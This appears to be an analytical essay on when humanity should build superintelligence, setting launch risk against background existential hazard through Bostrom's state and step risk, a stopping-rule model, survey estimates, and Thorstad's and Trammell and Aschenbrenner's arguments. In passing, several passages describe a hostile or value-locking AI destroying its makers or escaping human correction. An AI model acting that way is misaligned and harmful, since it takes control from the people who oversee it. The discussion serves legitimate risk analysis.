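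Ord replies that this makes the case for progress depend on impatience, because people get the good things sooner but get fewer of them. He calls it "robbing tomorrow to pay for today" and doubts that supporters of progress want their case to depend on caring less about whoever lives at the end. He thinks economists missed the problem partly because their models often discount the future, and partly because many of the models have no end date. Without an end date, there is always another year to bring forward. He compares this to a Ponzi scheme in which each year takes its improvement from the next and the debt never comes due.

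## Two kinds of risk and the best time to go ahead

Since starting a long future sooner adds little to its value, the date of the transition matters mainly because it affects humanity's chance of survival. A simple model shows how long it is worth waiting for safer superintelligence while other dangers accumulate.

### State risk and step risk

Bostrom distinguished state risk from step risk in *Superintelligence* (2014). State risk comes from being in a dangerous condition, and it adds up for as long as the condition lasts. His example is a soldier looking over a parapet, who is more likely to be hit by a sniper the longer he looks. Asteroids and nuclear arsenals threaten humanity in the same way. A danger with a 0.1% chance of destroying civilisation each year has about a 10% chance of doing so within a century, and a 24% chance within 270 years.

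Step risk comes from making a particular change. Bostrom compares it to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger, though it may be worth waiting for a map of the mines. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* describes AI as perhaps the clearest step risk humanity faces, and adds that there is no general presumption for or against postponing step risks. A delay makes the step safer only if people use it to prepare.

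In 2014 Bostrom expected the danger of creating superintelligence to fall a good deal over several decades. Researchers had only recently begun working on how to control it, and societies might also become more peaceful and better at cooperating. He thought an existential catastrophe from other causes was very unlikely in any one decade at the current level of technology, so a decade's delay would add little state risk and could allow time for a lot of preparation.

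*Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's book, summarises an objection by Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers can detect about 10^22 stars but have seen no sign of a civilisation spreading from any of them, so at least one step towards settling space must be extremely hard. If that step is still ahead of us, it is probably not a runaway superintelligence, which could spread through space as visibly as its makers would have. The danger would then have to come before superintelligence, and state risk would be higher than Bostrom judged. But the lack of visible civilisations is only weak evidence that waiting is dangerous, because the hard step may well be in the past, as Hanson and colleagues suppose. A commenter on the post also pointed out that a machine could destroy its makers without going on to spread through space.

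Some technologies carry both kinds of risk. Inventing cheap tools for engineering pathogens is a step risk, and the world then faces a state risk for as long as thousands of people own those tools. Superintelligence is a pure step risk only if the transition is quick and settles humanity's fate.

### Which technology comes first

Bostrom's main argument for an early transition is about the order in which technologies arrive. Superintelligence could protect people from engineered pathogens, but engineered pathogens would not make superintelligence safer. Suppose the tools for making such pathogens carry a 10% risk of existential catastrophe and superintelligence carries a 20% risk. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it removes the pathogen risk, so humanity's chance of survival is 80%. If the tools come first, humanity has to survive both risks, and its chance is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%.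 The argument can work even if superintelligence is the most dangerous technology.

It assumes, however, that superintelligence is equally dangerous whether it comes before or after the pathogens. If researchers used the extra years to cut its risk from 20% to below 11%, humanity would do better to face the pathogens first. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) objects to what he calls the "reordering" strategy because rushing to get superintelligence first leaves less time to make it safe.

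McAleese would rather slow down the other dangerous technologies. Bostrom calls this differential technological development, which means delaying technologies that raise existential risk and speeding up those that lower it. Superintelligence would then arrive before the pathogen tools, without reducing the time for safety research. But governments would have to control several fields of research at once, and he admits they might find it hard to coordinate.

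Speeding up AI also does not reduce the risk from another dangerous technology if AI would arrive first anyway. *Differential technological development*, an early analysis by the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, gives the example of advanced AI arriving in 2050 and factories that build things atom by atom arriving in 2060. Bringing AI forward to 2045 would not reduce the risk from those factories.

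### When to stop waiting

The basic timing model needs three numbers:

- h is the background hazard, the yearly probability of an existential catastrophe from causes other than the transition.
- r₀ is the launch risk if the transition happened today.
- k is the rate of safety progress, the proportion by which launch risk falls each year.

For now, assume that h and k stay constant and that a successful transition ends the background hazard. The chance of surviving t years of waiting is e^(−ht), where e is about 2.718. Launch risk has by then fallen to r₀ × e^(−kt). The chance of a good outcome is the chance of surviving the wait multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds:

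P(t) = e^(−ht) × (1 − r₀ × e^(−kt)).

To find the best time, let r be the launch risk at some moment and consider waiting one more year. The year brings a catastrophe with probability h, but this only costs humanity something if the launch would have succeeded, so the cost is h × (1 − r). The gain is the fall in launch risk, k × r. Waiting is worthwhile as long as

k × r > h × (1 − r), which means r > h ÷ (h + k).

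People should therefore go ahead when launch risk has fallen to h ÷ (h + k). Solving for the time this takes gives

best wait = ln(r₀ × (h + k) ÷ h) ÷ k.

If the answer is zero or negative, they should go ahead at once.

If the background hazard is 0.1% a year and launch risk starts at 20% and falls by 5% a year, going ahead now gives an 80% chance of a good outcome. Waiting a year lowers that chance by about 0.08 percentage points through the background hazard but raises it by about one point through safer launch, so the wait is clearly worthwhile. The yearly gain then shrinks as launch risk falls. After about 46 years, launch risk is down to 2%, the yearly loss and gain are both about 0.1 points, and the chance of a good outcome peaks at about 94%. After 200 years it is only about 82%, because the background hazard has kept adding up even though launch risk is nearly zero.

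People don't need to hit the best date exactly, since in this example any wait between 30 and 80 years gives at least a 92% chance of a good outcome. The starting risk doesn't affect the launch risk at which people should go ahead, only how long it takes to reach that level. Doubling the starting risk to 40% would add 14 years to the best wait.

Binder (2021) generalised this model by letting both the hazard and the rate of safety progress vary. In Bostrom's summary, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. "Safety" here means the chance that a launch succeeds, so waiting is better as long as that chance rises each year by a larger proportion than the annual hazard. If the hazard is constant and launch risk falls by a steady proportion, this becomes the rule above.

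Binder's version also limits how long it can be worth waiting, however much safety improves. The final chance of success cannot be higher than the chance of surviving the wait. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, humanity's chance of surviving falls below 80% after about 223 years. Waiting 270 years would therefore be worse than launching today with a 20% risk, even if the extra time made superintelligence perfectly safe.

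### When centuries are worth waiting

The table keeps the starting launch risk at 20% and varies the other two numbers. Its last two columns compare a transition 30 years from now with one 300 years from now.

| Background hazard per year | Safety progress per year | Best wait | Launch risk at that point | Chance of a good outcome with the best wait | After 30 years | After 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
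| 1% | 5% | 4 years | 17% | 80% | 71% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 46 years | 2% | 94% | 93% | 74% |
| 0.01% | 5% | 92 years | 0.2% | 99% | 95% | 97% |
| 1% | 1% | None | 20% | 80% | 63% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 79 years | 9% | 84% | 83% | 73% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 300 years | 1% | 96% | 85% | 96% |

Waiting centuries is best only if the background hazard is low and safety progress is slow. If the hazard is high, humanity probably won't survive the wait. If progress is fast, people can finish most of the safety work much sooner. At a hazard of 0.01% a year, the best wait is 30 years if launch risk falls by 20% a year and 300 years if it falls by 1%. If launch risk falls by less than 0.04% a year, progress is too slow to justify any wait. Bostrom found a similar pattern in his 2026 model for people alive today.

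With a starting risk of 20%, the best wait can be as long as 300 years only if the background hazard is below about 0.027% a year, whatever the rate of safety progress. The slow history can still beat the fast one at a somewhat higher hazard, because waiting 300 years may be too long but still better than waiting 30. The break-even hazard is 0.017% a year if launch risk falls by 5% a year, and 0.056% if it falls by 1%. The fast history is better when the hazard is above that level.

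Open Philanthropy's analysis shows how close the comparison can be. In the 2008 survey of conference participants it used, the median estimate was a 19% chance of human extinction by 2100, including five percentage points from AI. Spreading the other 14 points evenly over the years from 2015 gives a hazard of about 0.16% a year. If 20 more years of research would halve the risk from AI, each year of research removes 0.125 points on average. This is less than the yearly hazard from other causes, so Open Philanthropy concluded that faster AI would make the average year safer. But research that halves the risk every 20 years reduces it most in the early years, so under the stopping rule the first three years of waiting would still be worthwhile.

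McAleese used very different guesses. He started from a launch risk of 50% and assumed it would fall by one percentage point a year until researchers solved the problem in about 50 years. He put total state risk at 0.003% a year, about 1/300 of the yearly fall in launch risk. With a straight-line fall, people should wait the full 50 years, because the last year of research removes as much risk as the first. McAleese thought state risk alone was low enough to allow a delay of 1,000 years. He thought the main reason to hurry was the risk from other new technologies, which he put at about 8% this century using Ord's estimates. Spread evenly, this is just under 0.1% a year, close to the hazard in the first example.

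### Galaxies lost while waiting

So far the model has left out the galaxies that move out of reach. Losing one five-billionth of them each year works like a tiny increase in h. It shortens the best wait of 46 years in the first example by about two minutes, and the best wait of 300 years in the other case by less than two hours.

Under cubic growth, the yearly loss is four parts in a billion, and even that would shorten the 46-year wait by only about 40 minutes.

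The loss of galaxies through delay would determine the best date only if there were almost no other reason to hurry. With no background hazard and safety progress of 5% a year, the best wait would be about 350 years. After that, another year of research would save less than the value of the galaxies lost by waiting.

Impatience has a far greater effect. For someone who cares only about the future after the transition and discounts it by 1% a year, the best wait in the first example falls from 46 years to two.

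### If success does not end the danger

The basic model assumes that a good superintelligence would protect humanity from all other dangers. Open Philanthropy thought it might protect against some dangers but not others. For example, biological weapons could become much less threatening while nuclear weapons kept their destructive power.

A successful transition could also create new dangers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a century of progress compressed into a decade, and its list of the last century's inventions includes the atomic bomb and biological and chemical weapons. Even if people kept control of machine intelligence, they might use it to build weapons faster than anyone could learn to manage them.

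If some hazard remains every year for ever, humanity is certain to end eventually, so the chance of surviving for good is no longer a useful measure. The expected amount of value still is. Suppose the yearly hazard after a successful transition is h₁. Humanity can then expect to last another 1 ÷ h₁ years. If a year is worth v₀ before the transition and v₁ after it, people should go ahead when launch risk reaches

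(h − h₁ × v₀ ÷ v₁) ÷ (h + k).

Suppose years before and after the transition are equally good. If success halves the background hazard in the first example to 0.05%, launch risk has to fall to 1% instead of 2% before it is best to launch, and the best wait rises from 46 years to 60. If success leaves the hazard unchanged, there is no reason to launch. But if the years afterwards are a thousand times better, the best wait is about 46 years even with an unchanged hazard, because humanity might never reach those years if it waits too long. So for anyone who expects billions of settled worlds, a hazard that continues after the transition hardly changes the best launch date.

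Continuing risk does reduce what is at stake. Harris, in *Summary*, describes the philosopher David Thorstad's argument that reducing existential risk is less overwhelmingly important if the risks are severe. Surviving one danger gains humanity less time if another is likely to destroy it soon afterwards. Trammell and Aschenbrenner report Thorstad's complaint that people have mostly asserted, without a strong defence, that humanity is in a temporary "time of perils". The assumption that success ends the danger is one such claim.

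### If the danger changes over time

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom expects the background risk to rise as other powerful technologies appear. In the first example, the best wait would fall from 46 years to 33 if this risk grew by 2% a year, and rise to 77 if it shrank by 2% a year. If it shrank faster than launch risk did, waiting would always make survival more likely.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a reason to expect the hazard to fall eventually. In one of their models, technology makes life more dangerous, but a society can give up some consumption to make itself safer. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more, so the hazard rises at first and then falls. If people could become rich and careful without superintelligence, long waits would be more attractive. A freeze on all technology would be worse, since it would leave society stuck with its present dangers.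 They point out that sending the world back to 1924 would make people live through the nuclear standoffs again.

But their argument for speed applies only when all the relevant technologies and safeguards advance together. In one of their examples, danger grows with technology while protective tools and policies improve at their own pace. Humanity may then survive for good if technology grows slowly enough, but catastrophe becomes certain if it grows too fast.

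A sudden danger can change the best date more than a gradual trend can. Suppose pathogen tools will arrive in ten years and bring a one-off risk of existential catastrophe, with everything else as in the first example. Launching superintelligence just before the tools arrive gives an 87% chance of a good outcome. Waiting the full 46 years gives a 94% chance, multiplied by the chance of surviving the tools. If the tools' risk is more than about 7%, launching early is better. The stopping rule can give the wrong date here because it compares each year only with the next, and in the ninth year another year of safety work still looks worthwhile.

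### If safety progress slows or stops

A constant k means that each year of work removes the same share of the remaining risk, however many centuries have passed. But some of the risk may be impossible to remove. If launch risk in the first example could never fall below 5%, the best wait would be 42 years instead of 46, and the chance of a good outcome would be 89% instead of 94%. If research stopped making progress after 20 years, it would be best to go ahead then, because waiting longer would only expose people to other dangers.

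A long wait could slow safety research. McAleese expects this work to become more useful as superintelligence gets closer, because researchers will know better what kind of machine they have to control. In the early decades of a 300-year ban, they might spend their time on designs that nobody ever uses.

Launch risk could even rise during a delay. McAleese worries about a "hardware overhang", in which computers become so cheap and powerful that many small groups can build superintelligence. These groups may not be able to pay for safety teams, and a government would find them harder to inspect than a few large companies. He suggests slowing hardware progress as well, so that delaying AI does not increase the number of groups able to build it. If governments restricted AI but let hardware advance, k could become negative, and waiting would then increase both kinds of risk.

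### If nobody can choose the date

The stopping rule is advice for a decision-maker who cares about everyone's survival and can choose when the transition happens. Binder noted that governments might care mainly about their own survival. Suppose a government thinks it has a 1% chance of being destroyed each year, while humanity's background hazard is 0.1%. With the other numbers from the first example, it would accept a launch risk of 17% and wait only four years. Humanity's chance of a good outcome would then be 83% instead of 94%.

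Binder pointed out that publishing a safety technique can therefore raise existential risk, even if the technique works. This happens when the technique makes the launch just safe enough for a selfish government but not yet safe enough for humanity. The government then launches earlier, when waiting would still have made the launch much safer.

Competition further strengthens the incentive to deploy early. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two states racing to deploy advanced AI. More research time makes the AI more likely to be safe, with diminishing returns, but each state also wants to be first. The paper leaves the best time to deploy for future research, but the stopping rule gives a rough idea of the incentive. Suppose a state thinks a rival has a 10% chance of launching first each year, and regards the rival's victory as no better than extinction.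 For that state, h is then about 10%. With safety progress of 5% a year, it would go ahead immediately even at a launch risk of 60%.

Rivals might instead stop each other. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a standoff, similar to nuclear deterrence, in which any state that made an aggressive bid to dominate through AI could expect others to sabotage its projects. This could postpone the transition, but sabotage might lead to war, which would add to the background hazard. The delay would last until one side thought it could hide or defend its project, whether or not launch risk had fallen far enough by then.

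## How dangerous it is to wait

In the timing model, the best date for superintelligence depends heavily on the background hazard. Nobody can measure this hazard directly, because humanity has never suffered an existential catastrophe. How long humans have survived puts an upper limit on the natural part of the hazard, but researchers have to rely on judgement to estimate the part that comes from human-made dangers.

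### Natural dangers

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, calculated how high the yearly risk of natural extinction could be, given how long humanity has survived. If the risk is μ every year, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. At a yearly risk of one in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be one in a million, so they treat any higher rate as practically ruled out. At one in 87,000, the chance would be one in ten, so the true rate is probably lower than that. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers the one in 87,000 figure to one in 870,000.

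This method covers unknown natural dangers as well as asteroids and supervolcanoes, because our ancestors lived with all of them. It does not cover newer dangers, such as nuclear weapons. Some cases fall in between, like a disease that arises naturally but spreads faster because of modern technology.

Survivorship bias could undermine the calculation. Only a species that has survived long enough to date its own fossils can make it, so its record might look long even if extinction were common. To test this, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues supposed that a species must take a further step, such as developing language or writing, before it can study its past. If that step happens by chance at a constant rate, the bounds change by less than a factor of two, however slow the step is. Where species die out quickly, the few that take the step must take it early, so they would look back on a short history.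 If extinction typically came after 1,000 years, a species able to study its past would typically be about 1,000 years old, not 200,000.

The bounds fail if the step always takes nearly 200,000 years regardless of chance, because every species able to do the calculation would then have a long record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think this is implausible, since almost all biological and cultural change depends partly on chance.

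Even at one in 87,000 a year, natural dangers would add only about 0.3% to the risk over the 270 years that separate the fast and slow histories. Ord's estimate in *The Precipice* was lower, at one in 10,000 per century. So if waiting is dangerous, it is because of things people have made or will make.

### Dangers that people have created

McAleese lists Ord's other estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe over a century. Ord gave one in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage. He gave one in 30 each for engineered pandemics and unforeseen man-made dangers, and one in 50 for the remaining man-made dangers. His estimate for AI was one in ten. Without AI, the chance of at least one of these catastrophes is about 9% over the century, or 0.09% a year, and nearly all of it comes from new technologies. These are one person's considered judgements, and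 Ord warned that each could easily be three times too high or too low.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked a larger group about extinction risk in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022 with results published in 2023. Superforecasters and experts made forecasts, argued over them for months and then revised them, but the two groups hardly moved closer together. The median superforecaster gave a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median expert gave 6%. For extinction caused by AI, the superforecasters' median was 0.38% and the experts' was 3%. For nuclear war, the medians were 0.074% and 0.55%. The groups disagreed most, in relative terms, about engineered pathogens, to which the superforecasters gave 0.01% and the experts 1%.

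The table shows five estimates converted to yearly rates. The tournament's rate is based on its median for all causes minus its median for AI. This is approximate, because medians need not add up. The last column shows how long it is best to wait if launch risk starts at 20% and falls by 5% a year.

| Estimate | As stated, without AI | Per year | Over 270 years | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
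| Tournament superforecasters (2023) | 0.6% by 2100 | 0.008% | 2% | 97 years |
| Tournament experts (2023) | 3% by 2100 | 0.04% | 10% | 65 years |
| Ord (2020) | 9% in a century | 0.09% | 22% | 48 years |
| Stern (2007) | 0.1% a year | 0.1% | 24% | 46 years |
| Participants at a 2008 Oxford conference | 14% by 2100 | 0.16% | 35% | 37 years |

The two oldest estimates deserve the least trust. Nicholas Stern assumed the 0.1% figure so that he could choose a discount rate for his review of the economics of climate change, and did not derive it from evidence about particular dangers. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use it in their model and call it "oft-cited". The conference participants had chosen to attend a meeting on global catastrophes, so they were probably more worried than most experts.

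The tournament used the most careful method, but its questions covered only extinction. Its figures are probably somewhat low as estimates of the background hazard because they leave out existential catastrophes that people survive. Its participants also had no record of forecasting such events, and nobody could reward them for being right about extinction. A range of 0.01% to 0.1% a year seems reasonable, though the true rate could easily lie outside it.

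Whether 30 years or 300 is better depends on where in this range the hazard lies. If safety work cuts launch risk by 5% a year, the slow history is better only when the hazard is below about 0.017%. The superforecasters' figure is below that level, while the experts' and Ord's are above it. If launch risk falls by only 1% a year, the slow history is also better at the experts' figure. A tenfold difference between estimates changes the best wait by only a few decades, but it can change which of the two dates is better.

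Most of the uncertainty is about how often a catastrophe would be permanent. In a 2024 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least ten million people by 2045. That is about 0.24% a year, some 240 times Ord's rate for an existential catastrophe from nuclear war. The two estimates are compatible if only about one such war in 240 would destroy humanity's future. *Extinction of the human species* explains that extinction is much harder to cause because a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce. Past disasters are little help in judging how likely that is, because all of them left plenty of survivors.

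### AI that falls short of superintelligence

A ban on superintelligence could leave weaker AI in use, and that AI might make the wait more dangerous. McAleese points out that only a few governments have ever been able to use nuclear weapons, but synthetic biology could eventually let almost anyone cause an existential catastrophe. AI that gives expert help with laboratory work would make biological weapons available to more people.

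The Forecasting Research Institute estimated part of this danger in 2025. The median expert in its survey thought there was a 0.3% chance each year that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000. If AI could match a team of top virologists at solving laboratory problems, the median rose to 1.5%. If AI models also had safeguards and all orders for synthetic DNA had to be screened, it fell to about 0.4%. On these figures, weaker AI could make such epidemics five times as likely, but fairly ordinary regulation could prevent most of the increase.

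The survey doesn't show whether the chance of extinction would rise in the same proportion. An epidemic that kills 100,000 people is less deadly than many ordinary flu pandemics have been. If the tournament experts' rate for engineered pathogens rose fivefold and nothing else changed, their total would rise from about 0.04% to 0.09% a year, and the best wait in the table would fall from 65 years to about 48.

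AI could also help people detect outbreaks and develop vaccines. A lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026) treats bioterrorism as a question of how technology changes the balance between offence and defence. That balance could shift during a long delay. An attacker needs one working pathogen, while defenders have to produce and distribute a vaccine, so AI may help attackers first even if defenders gain more in the end.

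Weaker AI might also cause a permanent loss without any attack. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes gradual disempowerment, in which people lose control over their society as growth produces harmful side effects. The surveys of nuclear and biological risk do not cover this danger. A ban on superintelligence that still let companies automate most of the economy would do little to prevent it.

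How much the hazard rises depends on what the delay restricts. If governments froze AI at roughly its present level, criminals could keep learning to use existing systems, but those systems would not improve. A ban on only the final step to superintelligence could leave humanity living for centuries with machines almost as capable as a superintelligence.

### Comparing the two dangers

McAleese concluded that delaying superintelligence tends to lower total existential risk if AI risk is large compared with the sum of the other risks, and tends to raise it otherwise. He started with an AI risk of 50%. He thought that a superintelligence built without any safety research might be 90% likely to cause an existential catastrophe, while Ord's 10% estimate assumed that people would make a serious effort to prevent one. Researchers had done only limited safety research by 2022, so McAleese chose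 a figure in between.

Comparing the sizes of the risks can be misleading, because the case for waiting also depends on how fast AI risk falls. McAleese guesses that each year of research lowers AI risk by about one percentage point. If so, speeding up would make sense only if the other risks exceeded about 1% a year.

No estimate in the table comes close to that. In a 2003 book, the astronomer Martin Rees put the chance of civilisational collapse by 2100 at 50%, or about 0.7% a year, and civilisation could recover from many kinds of collapse. If McAleese is even roughly right about safety progress, the first years of delay reduce total risk under every published estimate of the hazard.

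That does not justify waiting for centuries, and McAleese does not recommend it. He thinks that once the easier safety problems are solved, the yearly gain from waiting may fall below the risk that somebody invents another dangerous technology, such as self-replicating nanomachines. On Ord's figures, that would happen once safety progress slowed to about a tenth of the rate McAleese guesses.

Other dangers can also make the transition itself riskier. McAleese thinks a war between great powers is unlikely to be an existential catastrophe, but it could start a technological race and end cooperation on AI safety. Severe climate change might have a similar effect if it left countries poorer and more desperate. A delay that exposes the world to such a war may therefore raise launch risk even if humanity survives it.

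### The time of perils

Many people who think existential risk is high also believe that humanity is in a time of perils, a period of great danger that will end in lasting safety if humanity survives it. The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the idea. He imagined that many civilisations discover how to destroy themselves, and some learn to limit what they do with that knowledge while others perish.

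In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad works out how much less preventing extinction is worth if the danger never ends. Suppose that every century has the same value v and carries the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

v × (1 − r) ÷ r.

The future is worth four centuries like the present one if the risk is 20% per century, and 999 if it is 0.1%. Cutting the risk in this century alone by a fraction f gains f × v, where v is the value of one century, whatever the level of risk. Even removing all of this century's risk gains just one expected century, because the same risk returns in the next.

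Even if value grows quickly, reducing a high risk is worth less than one might expect. If the value of a century grows with the square of time, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 present centuries when the risk is 20%, and almost 50,000 when it is 0.2%. Without growth in value, even lowering a constant 20% risk by a tenth in every future century is worth only five-ninths of a century.

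If the danger is temporary, the result changes completely. The table gives Thorstad's figures for the value of cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18%, measured in centuries of present value.

| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | Perils last 5 centuries | Perils last 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 3 |

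Prevention has enormous value only if the perils are short and the safety afterwards is nearly complete. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. One faces this danger for a weekend and then expects a long life, so spending a lot to stay alive makes sense. The other faces it for a year and will almost certainly die whatever they do, so they are better off enjoying the time they have left.

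A billion-year future is likely only if risk stays extremely low. *Three Mistakes in “Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk”* shows that at a risk of 0.001% per thousand years, the chance of surviving a billion years is only about one in 22,000. Even the natural risk would be too high if it were near the ceiling of one in 870,000 a year. A civilisation that wanted to last that long would need to protect itself from natural risks as well as from its own inventions.

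Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad finds this too vague and tests it with two examples, unity and patience. China and India each contain more than 15% of the world's people, so uniting the world would multiply the population that either government cares about by less than seven. Even for a country with 5% of the world's people, the factor would be only 20. More patient institutions, such as commissioners for future generations, would help a little, but voters might reject a government much more patient than they are. Thorstad sees no sign that changes of this size could cut risk by a factor of thousands.

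Settling space might do more. Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, suspects that humanity has little long-term hope without a "real game-changer". If ten settlements each had an independent 20% chance of dying out in a century, the chance of all ten dying out in the same century would be about one in ten million. But dangers such as a hostile superintelligence could spread from one settlement to the rest, so the settlements' risks would not be independent.

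Defenders of the time of perils can also appeal to uncertainty. Even a one-in-ten chance that the perils last two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.01% makes the reduction in the table worth about 16 present centuries. A small chance of much greater safety would add more. The arithmetic is sound, but the argument makes the value of preventing extinction depend on an unlikely future, and it will not convince people who distrust arguments from small probabilities of huge gains.

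### What this means for an early transition

Superintelligence is perhaps the most plausible way for the perils to end, and Thorstad's objection does not rule it out. He mentions Bostrom's suggestion that AI might put civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risks, but sets it aside because it raises too many questions for one paper.

If superintelligence ended the time of perils, an earlier transition would shorten it. The table shows how long humanity could expect to survive if the background hazard stays at Ord's level until the transition and then changes to the level in the first column. It leaves out launch risk, so it shows only the benefit of an earlier transition.

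| Risk per century after the transition | Transition in 30 years | Transition in 300 years |
|---|---|---|
| 9% (no change) | 11 centuries | 11 centuries |
| 1% | 97 centuries | 78 centuries |
| 0.01% | 9,700 centuries | 7,600 centuries |

If the transition leaves the danger unchanged, its date doesn't affect how long humanity lasts, though it still affects how well people live during those 11 centuries. If the transition nearly ends the danger, the earlier date adds more than 2,000 centuries to humanity's expected survival. A launch risk about 22 percentage points higher would cancel that gain, since 78% of 9,700 centuries is about 7,600.

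The same launch risk would roughly cancel the gain in the 1% row. A shorter future reduces the value of haste and safety in nearly the same proportion, so Thorstad's objection gives little reason to prefer one to the other. It does make both less important relative to the interests of people alive now. On the impersonal view, eight billion present lives matter a good deal when weighed against a future of 11 centuries, though hardly at all against a billion years of settled galaxies.

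### Growing out of danger

The perils might also end because richer societies choose to spend more on safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calls this a "pivot to safety" and describes it as consistent with the data. Economists call the resulting rise and fall in danger a Kuznets curve, and some have proposed one for pollution.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner) gives the most developed version of this argument. It first assumes that the yearly hazard of existential catastrophe depends only on the level of technology. The chance of surviving forever is e^(−X), where X is the area under the graph of that hazard over time. Faster progress through every level of technology shrinks this area. If the area is already infinite, catastrophe is certain and a temporary acceleration makes no difference.

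They then add a choice about safety. Let A be the most that people could consume with existing technology, and let x be the share they actually consume. They give up the rest for safety, for example by paying for pandemic detection or banning a risky but profitable process. The hazard is

δ̄ × A^α × x^β,

where δ̄ sets the overall scale, α measures how quickly technology adds danger, and β measures how strongly sacrifice reduces it. They assume that β is greater than α. This means that if technology advanced and people spent all the gains on safety, keeping their consumption the same, the hazard would fall.

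Whether people choose enough safety depends on a third number, γ, which measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. If γ is above 1, each doubling of consumption adds less to well-being than the last. Giving up 1% of consumption then barely lowers well-being in a very rich society, while the value of its future remains substantial. The society therefore accepts less and less danger, and the hazard falls fast enough for lasting survival to be possible. If γ is 1 or below, catastrophe is certain eventually, even with the best policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5 as a central estimate from economic research.

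In the simulation, technology grows by 2% a year, today's hazard is 0.1%, and the danger begins to fall about 25 years from now. Humanity's chance of lasting survival is then about 65%. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because people skip ten years of danger.

That gain is useful, but small compared with the possible benefits of safety research. It comes to about 0.07 points for each year skipped, whereas McAleese guessed that one year of AI safety research would remove a whole point. The simulation also provides no evidence about when the danger will peak, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the numbers to match the hazard they assumed for today and to make the curve easy to see.

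### When faster growth adds danger

According to the abstract of the December 2025 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper, the safest growth rate is typically above zero and "may easily be high", and growth below it sacrifices consumption without making humanity safer. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary on the paper, uses this to support a general rule that people should outrun danger instead of slowing down. The rule does not follow, because the paper's result depends on conditions that advanced AI may not meet.

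Most importantly, the new danger may be a step risk, or what Trammell and Aschenbrenner call a transition risk. In the 2024 version, they let the hazard depend on the speed of progress, raised to a power ζ. If ζ is 1, each dangerous experiment carries the same risk however quickly people run it, so speed doesn't change the total risk. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed makes each year four times as dangerous but halves the number of years needed to reach a given level of technology, so the total risk of getting there doubles.

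Good policy can make acceleration safer even here, since a richer and more endangered society takes more precautions. Once people have begun to sacrifice consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers the total risk whenever ζ is below 5, using the simulation's numbers. But this threshold depends on safety measures that protect against several experiments at once, such as testing wastewater for new diseases, rather than equipment that every laboratory has to buy for itself or checks on each new AI system. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that acceleration may well increase transition risk in other plausible models.

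The policy assumption is weaker still. The model has one planner who chooses the best balance between consumption and safety, whereas the real world has about 200 governments. Each country would suffer only a fraction of the harm from a global catastrophe and would like the others to pay for preventing it. A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* adds that fear of conquest can drive countries to build dangerous weapons no matter how rich they become. A rich world with two hostile superpowers could be more dangerous than a poorer world at peace.

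AI could also interrupt the pivot to safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* notes that if powerful AI locks in its values before people realise that growth has become dangerous, the AI may underestimate the danger and fail to reduce it. In that case, reaching the dangerous part of the curve quickly would not lead to the safe part.

Thorstad made a technical objection to Aschenbrenner's 2020 draft, which treated consumption as the cause of the danger. People who expect high existential risk mostly blame new technologies such as AI and synthetic biology, so consuming less might not help. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a system that can push an asteroid away from Earth could push one towards it. The later version answers the first point by making danger grow directly with technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this version withstands the criticism. But it still assumes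 that enough sacrifice can bring the danger as close to zero as people like, and the asteroid example shows why that might be false.

The model gives a good reason not to slow down medicine, energy and safety research in the hope of avoiding extinction. It gives much less reason to hurry superintelligence, which is mainly a transition risk and which competing AI companies are developing.

### The danger of standing still

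A wait of centuries could also mean a halt to all technological progress, perhaps after a collapse or under a very broad ban. A permanent halt would make catastrophe certain if any danger remained, and in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model progress can be too slow even if it never stops. With the numbers from their simulation, lasting survival is possible only if technology grows faster than the fifth power of time. Technology that grew exactly as the fifth power of time would be growing by 5% a year after a century and by 0.5% a year after a thousand years.

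A commenter in an earlier discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* doubted that stagnation would be so dangerous. If growth stopped for 1,000 years, they argued, the hazard might drop close to zero, because nobody would be inventing new ways to destroy the world. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that a complete halt is safest if all the danger comes from new inventions. But in a passage that 2PM quotes from their latest version, they write that the safest growth rate is above zero if existing technologies pose any danger.

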